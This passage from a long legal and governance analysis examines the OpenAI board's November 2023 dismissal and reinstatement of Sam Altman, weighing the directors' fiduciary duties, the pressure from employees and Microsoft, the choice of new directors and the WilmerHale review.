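The board's duty to judge the business is also hard to dispute. The nonprofit did nearly all of its work through its for-profit subsidiaries, so most of its own activity was supervising them.

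The claim about information is weaker, because a chief executive is not a board's only source. Sutskever and Murati were already telling the outside directors a good deal. The directors could also have asked for the deployment safety board's records, hired a small staff of their own, or had a senior safety employee report directly to them, as internal auditors at large companies do to a board committee. But outside directors with other jobs depend on management even to know what to ask. Toner said on the 2024 podcast that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, which made it basically impossible to know how well they were working. Most people who could have corrected him worked for him. Even a board that can bypass its chief executive on one subject for a while can hardly do so on every subject for years.

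The conclusion has a larger gap, because the argument gives the board a good reason to act but not necessarily to dismiss Altman. To show that keeping him endangered the purpose, the directors would have to compare OpenAI under a poorly supervised Altman with OpenAI after his dismissal, and the argument covers only half of that comparison. It also does not rule out other remedies, such as new reporting lines or a suspension during an investigation, which would have addressed the same problem.

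### Whether it would justify dismissing anyone

The argument isn't specific to AI. The directors of a food bank need accurate figures from its manager, and the same reasoning would let them dismiss a manager who kept misstating how many meals went out. This breadth is no reason to reject the argument, because charity boards are generally free to dismiss executives they distrust, and OpenAI's bylaws let its board do so without cause. But an argument this broad does little to show whether OpenAI's mission, more than another charity's, called for a dismissal.

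OpenAI's mission matters here because a mistake could do so much harm. A food bank can correct bad figures the following month. If a company releases a system more capable than people at most work, and its board learns afterward that nobody reviewed it properly, the harm may be impossible to undo. McCauley's point about rising stakes makes most sense here, because an information problem that was tolerable in 2018 might not have been tolerable in 2023. However, high stakes also make a botched dismissal more damaging, so the directors cannot treat them only as support for their decision.

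Directors could also abuse the argument by claiming to distrust a chief executive they wanted gone for some other reason, and then invoking the mission. The only real protection is to ask what the distrust was based on. The incidents that the OpenAI directors knew about firsthand, such as the Startup Fund, therefore support the mission argument better than any general statement about AGI.

### What the nonprofit scholars and Musk's expert said

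Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz reach a similar conclusion more directly in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*. They write that directors owe their duties to the nonprofit "in light of its charitable purposes", and that these directors seemed worried that they could no longer tell whether Altman was advancing those purposes. They conclude that, if so, the directors were fulfilling their duties by assessing whether he was.

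The three scholars' conclusion depends on the "if so," and the later testimony of Toner and McCauley goes a long way toward meeting that condition. But on this account the directors fulfilled their duties by assessing Altman's management. A board could make the same assessment and keep its chief executive, so the scholars' view supports the directors' right to assess Altman more than their decision to dismiss him. The scholars' reasoning also doesn't depend on the 2015 purpose clause they quote, because a board has to assess its managers whatever the charity's purpose is.

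Schizer, who testified for Musk in 2026, came closer to endorsing a dismissal. He was a former dean of Columbia Law School and had spent three years running a nonprofit with more than a thousand employees. Musk's lawyers retained him at $1,500 an hour, and he estimated that he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 from the case so far. He told the jury that directors owe a nonprofit care, loyalty and fidelity to its mission. Fidelity to mission is another name for the duty of obedience. He said that a board may properly discharge its chief executive if it determines that he is not advancing the mission. He also called AI safety a core part of OpenAI's mission, and partly for that reason he condemned the conduct in Molo's hypothetical about GPT-4 Turbo.

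Schizer assumed the facts that Molo put to him, and Murati's evidence contradicts the assumed fact about the missing review. He was describing the customary practices of nonprofits, and a board can depart from custom without breaching a duty. He approved of dismissing a chief executive who fails to advance the mission, but the board announced only that Altman had not been candid. Anyone who relies on Schizer to defend the four directors must still connect that lack of candor to a failure to advance the mission.

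Randall Jackson, a lawyer for Microsoft, attacked Schizer's lack of expertise in AI. Schizer replied that he did not need it to evaluate a nonprofit board's responsibilities. He was right about the general duties, though someone who knew the technology could better judge how much a missed review would matter. OpenAI called three experts to rebut him, ABC7 News reports. According to Compass Lexecon (2026), a consulting firm that worked for the defense, OpenAI's lawyers had retained Professors Daniel Hemel, Ilya Strebulaev and Somesh Jha. The jury decided unanimously, in less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the claims. The jury therefore did not decide whether Schizer was right.

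### The case that the dismissal harmed the mission

The opposing case also begins with OpenAI's own principles. In its Charter, OpenAI said that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to address AGI's effect on society, and that advocacy alone would not be enough. On this view, a charity that falls behind in research can ensure little about AGI, because others will build it and decide how to use it.

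Many of the researchers who threatened to leave would have gone to Microsoft and continued much the same work inside an ordinary company, with no charity in control of it. The nonprofit would have lost its influence over the technology without making it any safer.

Research also costs a lot of money. A former employee described OpenAI to Platformer as "a money incinerator", and ChatGPT was far from profitable in November 2023. Altman was raising new capital when the board dismissed him. He testified in 2026 that only a for-profit structure could raise the money that safe, powerful AI required, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Taylor, who chairs the board, testified that the ability to attract investment "significantly derisks our ability to achieve our mission over time", as California Insider's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership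 With OpenAI* reports. Taylor was defending the 2025 reorganization, but his reasoning also applies to 2023.

The charity's own wealth was at risk too. While cross-examining Schizer, Jackson put the current value of the nonprofit's stake in the business at $200 billion and asked whether a lack of money kept OpenAI from pursuing any part of its mission. Schizer answered only that it could have had more. The four directors could not have known that figure, but they knew that any future wealth of the charity depended almost entirely on the business.

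Robison reports that Vinod Khosla, an early investor, said the directors could have set back the benefits of AI for the whole world by misapplying their "religion of 'effective altruism'". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and Toner and McCauley had worked in it. Khosla had money at stake, but his argument does not depend on that. If AGI would cure diseases, people who have to wait longer for it are worse off, and they are part of the humanity that the purpose clause covers.

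Sutskever, one of the four directors, came to agree with much of this. OpenAI's executives told the board that the company's destruction would be inconsistent with the mission, and Toner disagreed. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but for him the answer at that point "was definitely 'No'". He had not expected the dismissal to force such a choice.

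### How well that case holds up

The opposing case shows that the dismissal was dangerous, but not that the mission forbade it. If a threatened walkout made a dismissal unlawful, the board could never dismiss a sufficiently popular chief executive, and the charity would control its business only formally. The purpose clause does not require the board to keep whomever the staff prefer. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz add that the employees' letter might have meant more if its signers had not stood to profit from the company's valuation.

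The mission may also need less money and research than OpenAI's leaders assume. In its Charter, OpenAI committed to considering its mission fulfilled if its work "aids others to achieve this outcome". Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, accepted under cross-examination that commercial AI products need computing power, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". This is hard to accept completely, because researchers need computing power to study the most capable models, and outsiders may not have access to those models.

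The directors' defenders can also point to later events. Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's work on keeping advanced AI under human control, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Campbell testified that OpenAI dissolved her team at the end of that year. These events suggest that the directors were right to worry. But they came after the failed dismissal and may be partly a result of it, because it led to Toner and McCauley losing their board seats. Campbell was concerned that the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience of safety.

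### Why one purpose supports both sides

A narrower purpose would have settled more of this dispute. The judge in the *Manhattan Eye* case could see that running diagnostic clinics is different from running a specialist hospital. OpenAI's purpose clause does not set a standard for what benefits humanity or for how much risk is acceptable in pursuing that benefit. People who think AGI is close and dangerous will read the clause as requiring control, while those who think careful developers must stay ahead of careless ones will read it as requiring growth. They disagree mostly about the future of the technology, which a court has no good way to predict.

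*Oberly*'s rule against acts that pose a "palpable and identifiable threat" to a charity's goals is hard to apply for the same reason. Losing the staff would plainly have threatened the nonprofit's assets. Whether it would have threatened the goal of AGI that benefits humanity depends on how much worse Microsoft would have handled the same research, and reasonable people can disagree about that. A judge would therefore apply the business judgment rule and ask whether the directors honestly and rationally believed they were serving the charity's purpose.

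Governance Intelligence, a trade publication, reads Fried and Reiter's paper as a warning that boards without clear accountability can destabilize their companies, particularly if the mission is broad, contentious or hard to measure. The events at OpenAI over a week in November 2023 fit that description. The warning is a persuasive criticism of OpenAI's governance design, but the mission's breadth helps the four directors legally because it gives the board more discretion.

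### What the board's records would have had to contain

Notes from before the vote could show how the directors understood the purpose, but none are public. Neither the 16 November document, as Field describes it, nor the opening charge in Sutskever's memo mentions the mission. If the directors acted only by written consent, there may be no minutes, though they may have exchanged emails that serve as a record.

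To show that they were reasoning from the mission and not just quoting it, the directors would have had to identify a judgment that the mission required of them and that Altman's conduct prevented, such as whether OpenAI's safety reviews were reliable enough for the next model. They would also have had to explain why closer supervision or a suspension would not be enough, and to consider what would happen to the mission if researchers left or Microsoft withdrew its support, and why they expected the charity to be better placed even so. The directors could have covered all of this in two pages of notes in early November.

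Delaware law does not require directors to write down their reasons, so the lack of such notes would not make the dismissal unlawful, though it does make the directors' motives harder to establish. Toner gave her clearest explanation three weeks after the vote, when she had a reputation to defend. Sutskever's remark to the staff came much sooner and is the best early evidence that a director was considering the mission. But it was a single sentence, and within three days he had signed the petition to bring Altman back.

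## The decision to reinstate him and replace the board

The four directors had the right to give in, and by 21 November their other options were probably worse. Nearly all the staff had threatened to leave, Microsoft had offered to hire them, and Sutskever had changed sides. But the directors owed the nonprofit the same duties when they brought Altman back and handed over the board as when they dismissed him. They secured an inquiry and kept Altman off the board for the time being. In return they gave up control of the charity, with few guarantees about how their successors would use it.

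### The same duties a second time

After removing Altman and Brockman, the four remaining directors were the whole board and the only members, so they alone could appoint a chief executive or elect directors. With all four present, either step took three votes. Sutskever and D'Angelo together could only have produced a tie, so Toner or McCauley had to agree to the deal or resign. The board, including Sutskever, voted to reinstate Altman, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026).

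Sutskever had the most obvious conflict of interest, because his vested shares, worth about $4 billion, could have become worthless if OpenAI collapsed. He testified in 2025 that on the Saturday after the dismissal he had not been concerned about losing them. *Sutskever's concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that he told the jury in 2026 that if he had not reversed himself, "the company would be destroyed". He also called his reversal "a Hail Mary". D'Angelo's conflict was smaller. He kept his seat under the deal, and his company's product Poe ran partly on OpenAI's models. Toner and McCauley had no reported stake in the business, and they lost their seats. Two conflicted directors out of four would again fall short of the majority a challenger needs.

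Directors can give in to a threat without breaching their duties. In *Polk v. Good* (1986), Texaco's directors had paid a premium to buy out the Bass family, whose large shareholding they saw as a takeover threat. Shareholders sued, and the Delaware Supreme Court approved a modest settlement because the shareholders' claims looked weak. Most of the directors were independent, they had taken advice, and the buyout was a reasonable response to the threat.

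The resignations are harder to defend. Directors can normally resign whenever they like, but the 2013 Puda Coal case suggests that they take a legal risk if they leave a company in the hands of someone they distrust. Shareholders accused the company's chairman of secretly taking its main business for himself. The independent directors found out, met resistance and quit. The Court of Chancery let the claims against those directors go ahead, and the judge doubted that directors in that position could simply resign.

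The four directors had accused Altman of a lack of candor, which is far less serious than the theft in Puda Coal. But if they had resigned and let him choose the next board alone, they would have come close to doing what the Puda Coal directors did. The inquiry and the identity of the new directors therefore mattered legally as well as for the board's reputation.

A reviewer would also ask what the directors learned between Sunday and Tuesday. In their Sunday statement, which Field quotes, they called the dismissal "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI". Two days later they agreed to reinstate Altman. They had new facts by then, since the employees' letter, Microsoft's hiring of Altman and Sutskever's defection all came after the statement. But executives had already been warning them that OpenAI would collapse, so it is fair to ask why the directors had committed themselves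 so firmly.

### The pressure on the board

The employees' letter had about 500 signatures when it became public on the morning of Monday 20 November. Accounts give different totals because people kept signing. The number passed 700 that day and reached about 745 of 770 by Tuesday, or 97% of the staff. Field's figure of more than 750 may be a later count. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, although he was one of the directors whose resignation the employees demanded.

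Not everyone signed out of loyalty to Altman. Campbell, the former OpenAI safety employee, told the jury that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety, according to an account reposted by Sarkari Forms.

Employees also had money at stake in the planned share sale, which valued the business at about $86 billion. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, gives $80 billion for the sale that closed in February 2024, up from $29 billion a year earlier. On either figure, employees' shares had nearly tripled in value. During the crisis, according to the chapter, outside investors were pulling out of such sales and considering valuing OpenAI's equity at zero.

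Employees' shares gave them a strong reason to want Altman back but a much weaker reason to carry out their threat to leave, because they could collect only if OpenAI survived. Some of them must therefore have been bluffing. But Microsoft made the threat more believable by promising to match their pay, and the directors could not know how many would go. Losing even a hundred key researchers would have done much of the damage of a mass departure.

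By 18 November, the day after the dismissal, Microsoft's lawyers were drawing up paperwork for a new company to take in the departing staff, California Insider reports from documents disclosed in court. "We wanted to hang on to the band," Nadella testified, according to Courthouse News. He said he wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a rival or joining Google or Musk.

Microsoft had a large investment to protect. In January 2023 its president, Brad Smith, had sent its board a memo projecting a $92 billion return on the $13 billion the company was putting into OpenAI, GeekWire reports.

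OpenAI was the more dependent partner in its relationship with Microsoft. Much of Microsoft's investment reportedly consisted of credits for its cloud computing service, and according to the Harvard chapter, Altman told an interviewer that losing access to Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyze OpenAI's work. Nadella told a journalist during the crisis that Microsoft had "all the IP rights and all the capability" and was "below them, above them, around them", according to The American Bazaar. He explained in court that he had been reassuring customers who relied on OpenAI's technology. Zilis took the remark as a claim of complete control and found it "terrifying" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle over OpenAI*).

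No published testimony describes Microsoft threatening to cut off OpenAI's computing power. Microsoft didn't need to, because the directors could foresee what would happen if the relationship broke down.

Fortune (2023) reported on 19 November that two other investors, Thrive Capital and Tiger Global, were working with Microsoft to bring Altman back and were already reviewing possible new directors. The two firms had no vote, but Thrive was leading the share sale and could withdraw from it.

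The directors came under legal pressure too. Toner told The Wall Street Journal that a company lawyer had argued the directors would breach their fiduciary duties if they did not resign and OpenAI fell apart. Robison reports that she regarded this as an intimidation tactic. The argument was legally weak, because directors do not breach their duties just because a business fails, and these directors owed theirs to the charity's purpose. The argument was stronger if the lawyer meant only that the directors had to take the risk of collapse seriously.

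### Holding out under Shear

The directors could have kept Shear and waited for his report. He had promised to hire an independent investigator and produce the report within 30 days, which is roughly what the board should have arranged before it dismissed anyone. If the staff had accepted this, the charity would have kept its authority and Altman would have had a fair hearing.

Little that happened that week suggests that they would have. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, had reportedly turned the job down before Shear took it. More than a hundred of OpenAI's customers had contacted Anthropic, according to press reports. Altman was already at Microsoft, so employees who wanted to work for him could follow him there.

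A better explanation from the board might not have helped much either. Murati knew more of the evidence than almost anyone. Early on Monday morning she texted Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive, but in the same exchange she told him she hoped Nadella could undo their decision.

### Combining with Anthropic

Sutskever testified in 2025 that Toner told the other directors, on a call the Saturday or Sunday after the dismissal, about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He said the board then spoke to Anthropic's leaders, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela. Anthropic's leaders were excited by the idea but raised practical obstacles, which Sutskever could not identify, and the discussions ended almost at once. He was "very unhappy" about the proposal, but recalled that the other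 directors were a lot more supportive, Toner most of all.

Toner publicly denied parts of this after the transcript came out. In a post reprinted in Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition*, she wrote that she was not the one who made the call with Anthropic happen. She also appears to deny that any of the three directors other than Sutskever had supported a merger, though her sentence is awkwardly worded.

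The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggested. Toner did not deny that the call took place, and Sutskever testified that he did not know whether she had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her. Marketing AI Institute's summary, in which he identified her as suggesting the merger, goes further than his testimony. Toner and Sutskever do disagree about how the other directors felt about the merger. Only Sutskever was under oath, but he had disliked the idea from the start and was recalling a short call two years later, and Toner knew her own view better than he did. An account from D'Angelo or McCauley could settle the disagreement.

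The idea of merging with Anthropic had some support in OpenAI's Charter, which commits OpenAI to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. Anthropic was not ahead of OpenAI in November 2023, so the commitment did not strictly apply, but directors who took it seriously could reasonably consider merging with a rival known for caution.

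A merger would have been difficult to carry out. Anthropic was a for-profit company with investors including Google and Amazon. The nonprofit could not simply hand it a business worth tens of billions of dollars, because a transfer of charitable assets that large would have brought in the attorneys general. Microsoft also had rights in the technology, and employees who were threatening to leave over Altman were unlikely to stay to work for his competitor.

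OpenAI's lawyer also asked Sutskever about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization connected with Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei. Delaware courts rarely treat such social and professional ties as disqualifying. If the talks had gone further, though, the board would have been wise to have someone other than Toner lead them.

### Taking him back without leaving

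Altman could also have returned while the old directors stayed. This would have been the smallest correction, because it would have left the charity's governance unchanged. The board could have admitted that it had acted too fast and ordered the investigation it had skipped.

Murati tried to reinstate Altman during her weekend as interim chief executive by rehiring him, and she told him that D'Angelo knew. But under the bylaws only the board elects officers, so she could give him a job but could not make him chief executive again. The board replaced her with Shear instead of reinstating Altman.

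D'Angelo was meanwhile looking for what Altman called "a configuration" that the directors would accept, but Altman and Nadella told him it did not work. Fortune (2023) reported that by Sunday the directors had agreed in principle to step down but refused to do so officially while they vetted replacements. Altman insisted that existing directors leave. He had an obvious personal reason, but the directors also had reason to doubt an arrangement that kept them on the board after his return, because they would have had to rely on what he told them after saying publicly that they could not.

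### Winding up

The last possibility was to close OpenAI. The certificate of incorporation requires that, if the nonprofit dissolves, any assets left after it pays its debts go to another tax-exempt charity, so neither the directors nor the investors could have divided up its property.

Dissolving the nonprofit would not have closed the business, however. The nonprofit's most valuable asset was its control of the subsidiaries, and another charity would have inherited that control along with the angry staff and the dependence on Microsoft. Closing the subsidiaries as well would have meant dealing with creditors, investors and Microsoft's licenses, which takes many months. Nobody is known to have proposed either course as a plan. The possibility matters mainly because Toner commented on it.

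### "Consistent with the mission"

Employees complained in their letter that the board had told the leadership team that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission." They did not name the speaker, but Sutskever attributed the remark to Toner in his deposition. He remembered only the gist and thought she had put it even more directly. Press accounts at the time reported that she used the softer "could be."

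"Could be" means that the charity's purpose does not always require OpenAI to survive, while "would be" is closer to a claim that destroying OpenAI that week would have served that purpose, or at least not harmed it.

Toner was answering the executives' argument that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman and that this would be contrary to its mission. She disagreed with the second claim and refused to accept that the mission obliged the board to give in. She did not propose destroying the company, although some retellings imply that she did.

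OpenAI's Charter supports her general point. In it, OpenAI's leaders wrote that their "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". They also promised to assist a rival, which makes sense only if the mission can succeed without OpenAI leading the field.

Charity law supports it too. A charity that exists to eradicate a disease ought to close when the disease is gone, and directors who kept it open would be putting the institution ahead of its purpose. A board can also close a charity that has started to do more harm than good.

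Toner's point is much weaker when applied to the facts of that week. *Oberly v. Kirby* requires charity directors to protect assets as well as advance goals, and a collapse that scatters the assets is very different from an orderly closure that passes them to another charity. Many of the researchers would have gone to Microsoft, which already had rights in the technology and would have paid the charity nothing for hiring them. Toner could reply that the upheaval would have slowed their work, or that Microsoft would have been more careful than Altman. Neither seems certain enough to justify losing nearly everything the charity controlled.

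The remark made more sense as a bargaining position. The employees and Microsoft had power over the directors only if the directors cared more about OpenAI's survival than about who ran it. Murati texted Altman that sending the employees' letter would not matter, because the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and did not want his "hand on agi". If she had been right, the board would not have made a deal the next day. But the remark backfired as a negotiating tactic, because employees cited it in their letter as evidence that the directors were unfit to govern.

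### Choosing the new directors

Taylor was the easiest choice. He had been co-chief executive of Salesforce and had chaired Twitter's board when Musk bought the company. Investors were considering him by the first weekend, and the employees suggested him in their letter.

The other seats took longer to fill. On 21 November Altman sent a group text to Nadella, Smith and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, asking for their views on candidates. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* describes the version of the exchange that became public during Nadella's testimony, with the names restored. The title quotes Scott's opinion of Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, as a candidate. Scott suggested Bing Gordon, a games executive, but dropped the idea when Nadella pointed out Gordon's ties to Amazon. Nadella testified that he objected to both Greene and Gordon because of their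 links to competitors. Microsoft's executives mentioned a dozen other people, including Scott, who jokingly suggested himself.

By evening Altman had proposed a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with himself as chief executive but not a director. Smith found Summers intelligent "but so mercurial" and thought him too risky. Altman wrote of the plan, "it's bullshit but i want to save this", and asked whether the Microsoft executives could live with it. Nadella asked if he could call Summers that night.

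| Candidate | Support | Objections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor | Investors, employees, Altman | None reported | Chair |
| Lawrence Summers | Altman, as a compromise | Smith | Director |
| Adam D'Angelo | Altman, as a compromise | None in the texts | Stayed |
| Diane Greene | Unclear | Scott and Nadella | Not chosen |
| Bing Gordon | Scott, at first | Nadella | Not chosen |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Nadella | None reported | Joined in 2024 |

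Altman's tone suggests that Summers and D'Angelo were concessions to the departing directors. Summers, a former Treasury secretary and president of Harvard, did not depend on Altman for his reputation. D'Angelo had voted for the dismissal and knew the reasons for it, so the new board would not have to rely on Altman's version of events. He had also done more than any other director to find a settlement.

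Musk's lawyers have described the outcome as a takeover. In the complaint reprinted in HackerNoon's *Microsoft's Shadow Looms Over OpenAI*, they alleged that Altman and Microsoft forced out most of the board and installed allies "handpicked by Altman and blessed by Microsoft". The texts partly support this. Altman proposed the final three board members to Microsoft before the deal closed, and the two people Nadella opposed did not get seats.

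But D'Angelo was hardly an ally, Summers joined despite Smith's doubts, and the first board included none of the people Microsoft's executives suggested. Nadella testified that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. Legally it could have, but it was in a poor position to do so after losing its staff to Microsoft's job offers. Microsoft also pushed for an observer's seat, which let its representative attend meetings without voting. It gave up the seat in July 2024, according to Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024).

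### What each side gave up

Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their seats on the board. An inquiry into Altman's conduct would have had little credibility if he had helped supervise it. If both men had joined the new board's three directors, they would also have held two of five votes and needed only one more to elect or remove directors without notice, under the same rule that the four directors had probably used against them.

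Altman's concession was real because he had an alternative. He testified that he could have made a lot of money and had a "much easier life" at Microsoft, according to California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*. He had also offered to walk away, on the night the talks failed, if that would help. These statements are self-serving, but he did accept terms he plainly disliked.

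Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats. Zilis said at the trial that she had been concerned to see directors "expelled" for voting to remove Altman. They had very little choice about leaving, but they were not technically expelled, since the deal needed their votes or their resignations.

In exchange, they got three things that Altman either did not want or did not need: D'Angelo stayed on the board, Altman and Brockman stayed off it, and there would be an independent inquiry. They did not get a promise to publish the investigators' full report or an earliest date for Altman's return as a director. The new board reappointed him as a director in March 2024, after the inquiry ended.

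As the only members, the four could have tried for more by amending the bylaws before they left, for example to bar the chief executive from the board for two years. The new members could have reversed the amendment by majority vote, but they would have had to do so deliberately and perhaps explain why. Altman might have refused to sign, though, and the departing directors had few threats left.

### Whether they saved the charity or surrendered it

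On one view, by reinstating Altman the directors saved the business, which was the only thing that made the charity important. Murati testified in 2026 that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that she had worried about it "completely blowing up", as Khaleej Times reports. Sutskever and Campbell both thought Altman's return was the way to prevent a collapse. The nonprofit owned little besides the business, so if the directors had stood by their principles and let it go, they would have been left with a small research foundation.

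These witnesses all describe a prediction that nobody can check, because the mass resignations never happened. Murati also helped create the danger by leading the staff against the board. But directors have to act on predictions, and this one came from people who knew the company well and disagreed about much else. It was a rational basis for the decision, which is all the business judgment rule requires.

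The opposing view is that the directors handed control of a charity to people who stood to profit from it. The Harvard chapter, which gives the fullest version of this argument, starts from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's theory of "amoral drift," in which public companies gradually abandon their social commitments. Boards fear that a less scrupulous buyer will take over, and they often believe the law requires them to maximize the company's value anyway. One remedy is to take power away from shareholders.

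OpenAI had done exactly that, but the chapter argues that the danger came instead from "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers who hold a large share of future profits and also provide something the company cannot replace. An unhappy ordinary shareholder can sell or sue, whereas OpenAI's researchers could withdraw their expertise and Microsoft could withdraw its computing power. Neither group had a vote, yet together they defeated a board that was accountable to nobody else.

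This explains very well why the dismissal failed. It is less convincing as a judgment on the decision to give in, because it assumes that the employees and Microsoft were motivated mainly by profit. Campbell signed for reasons of safety, and many employees believed that the board had treated Altman badly. The chapter concedes that it can only speculate about what happened inside OpenAI.

The board also surrendered less in law than in practice. The nonprofit still controlled the business, its purpose had not changed, and the new directors had the same power to dismiss Altman and owed the same duties as the old ones. But they could not credibly threaten to use that power. The board had lost most of that credibility before 21 November, because OpenAI had been paying its staff in equity and running its models on Microsoft's computers for years. The failed dismissal exposed how much this had weakened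 the board, and holding out for another week would not have restored its strength.

Preserving the business was therefore the better choice at the time, and probably an easy one to defend in court. The directors are more open to criticism for the board they left behind. When asked why none of the people he had suggested had a background in safety, Nadella testified that he had not thought safety was the problem. He wanted directors with enough "maturity" to keep OpenAI from collapsing. That was a sensible priority for Microsoft, but the charity existed to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, and neither of the two people who joined its board that week had made a career of studying the risks of AGI. The first three directors had the job of assembling a larger board, as Fortune (2023) reported on 22 November, so they could have filled that gap themselves.

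## What the WilmerHale review found and what it can prove

The law firm WilmerHale investigated Altman's dismissal for the new board and concluded that the four directors had been entitled to dismiss him but not obliged to. OpenAI published that conclusion in March 2024 without saying whether Altman had misled the old board. The findings are therefore decent evidence of what the four directors believed and how they decided, but very weak evidence of whether they were right about him.

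### Three months of work and a short summary

Altman was already back as chief executive when the inquiry began. In messages to staff that OpenAI published on Altman's return, Taylor promised steps to "further stabilize the OpenAI organization", including a review of recent events overseen by an independent committee of the board. The committee consisted of Taylor and Summers, who had both joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back. D'Angelo, the only other director, did not sit on it, which was sensible because he had voted for the dismissal and would be a witness. Taylor and Summers interviewed several law firms and on 8 December hired Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale.

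On 8 March 2024 OpenAI announced that the review was complete. WilmerHale had examined more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews with former directors, their advisers, OpenAI executives and others. The committee released a summary of fewer than 500 words, according to which WilmerHale found that:

- a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman led to the dismissal;
- the board's statement of 17 November "accurately recounted" its decision and its reasons;
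- the directors believed that dismissing Altman would ease internal management problems, and did not expect it to destabilize the company;
- the directors did not act out of concern about the safety or security of products, the speed of development, the company's finances or what OpenAI had told investors, customers and partners;
- the directors acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to answer;
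- they acted within their "broad discretion" to dismiss him, but his conduct "did not mandate removal".

Taylor also told reporters that day that the review "concluded the board acted in good faith", according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). The committee left this finding out of the published summary, but it may be the most valuable one for the four directors, because proof of bad faith is one of the few ways to overcome the business judgment rule.

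### A dismissal that was allowed but not required

The board could properly dismiss Altman for conduct that did not require dismissal, because it needed no cause to dismiss its chief executive. The governors of a school, for example, may replace a competent head because they want someone who will run it differently, but they would also do nothing wrong by keeping the head.

Removal would have been mandatory only if keeping Altman would have breached the directors' duties. Keeping a chief executive who was stealing from the charity would breach them, but perhaps few other cases would. Altman could therefore pass this test without having been candid. A board could conclude that its chief executive had misled it several times, decide that a warning was enough, and truthfully report that his conduct did not mandate removal.

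The committee's expression of full confidence in Altman suggests that WilmerHale did not prove he had told the board a serious lie. The committee could hardly have expressed that confidence if the lawyers had caught him in a flagrant lie about, say, whether a model had passed a safety review. Some commentators go further and argue that WilmerHale must have found no lies at all, because lying to a board would surely mandate removal. But that reasoning doesn't cover minor lies or lies the lawyers couldn't prove. Much of what the former directors complained of was also less clear-cut, such as Altman not volunteering facts and giving different accounts to different people.

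WilmerHale found that the old directors had acted within their powers and that the new ones could keep Altman without breaching their own duties. Each board got the finding it needed, and WilmerHale could reach both without deciding who had been telling the truth.

The criticisms of the process are well supported, and Sutskever later agreed under oath that it was rushed, but none of the criticisms amounts to a legal defect by itself. OpenAI reported no finding on whether the directors had breached their duty of care.

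Altman did get a chance to respond after his dismissal. In April 2026 the New Yorker published an article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz about whether people can trust him. *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes its account of a tense call on which the directors pressed Altman to acknowledge a pattern of deception. People on the call remembered him saying, "I can't change my personality." Altman told the magazine that he did not recall it. The remark could be a partial admission or exasperation. WilmerHale's criticism stands, because the call came too late to affect the decision to remove him. But the lawyers interviewed former directors who could have described the call, and OpenAI published nothing about it.

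### What a loss of trust does not explain

Gerut (2024) noted on the day, in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, that OpenAI did not explain what had caused the loss of trust. The published findings don't show whether Altman misled the board or the board became suspicious of an honest chief executive.

This is presumably why both sides can accept the phrase. Bloomberg reports that Altman used almost the same words at the 2026 trial, where former directors told the jury that the problem was with his honesty and candor.

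WilmerHale concluded that the old board's 17 November statement, which said Altman was not consistently candid, accurately recounted the board's reasons for removing him. This finding confirms that the directors acted for the reason they gave, which matters legally because it counts against any suggestion that they used candor as a pretext. It does not establish whether Altman was candid, because directors can sincerely hold a mistaken belief.

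The finding on product safety also concerns the directors' reasons, and it does not establish that OpenAI's safety reviews were sound. A director who doubted what she heard about those reviews, as McCauley did, could honestly say that she acted because she had lost trust and not because a product was unsafe. The finding agrees with what Toner said in December 2023 and closely resembles the list that Lightcap, the chief operating officer, gave employees the day after the dismissal, before anyone had investigated.

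OpenAI published no finding about Brockman's conduct, although WilmerHale's assignment covered his removal from the board as well as Altman's, and Sutskever had written a separate memo criticizing him. Taylor told reporters that trust had broken down between the old board and "Sam and Greg", but the committee named only Altman in its summary. The committee still expressed full confidence in both men.

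### How it measures up as an investigation

When a committee of a company's directors investigates a shareholder suit brought on the company's behalf and asks a Delaware court to end the case, *Zapata v. Maldonado* (1981) requires the company to prove that the committee was independent, acted in good faith and had a reasonable basis for its conclusions. No court had reason to apply that test to OpenAI's committee, but the same concerns suggest checking who commissioned the work, how much it covered, whether the lawyers reached the right witnesses, whether they left a written record, and how much the client disclosed.

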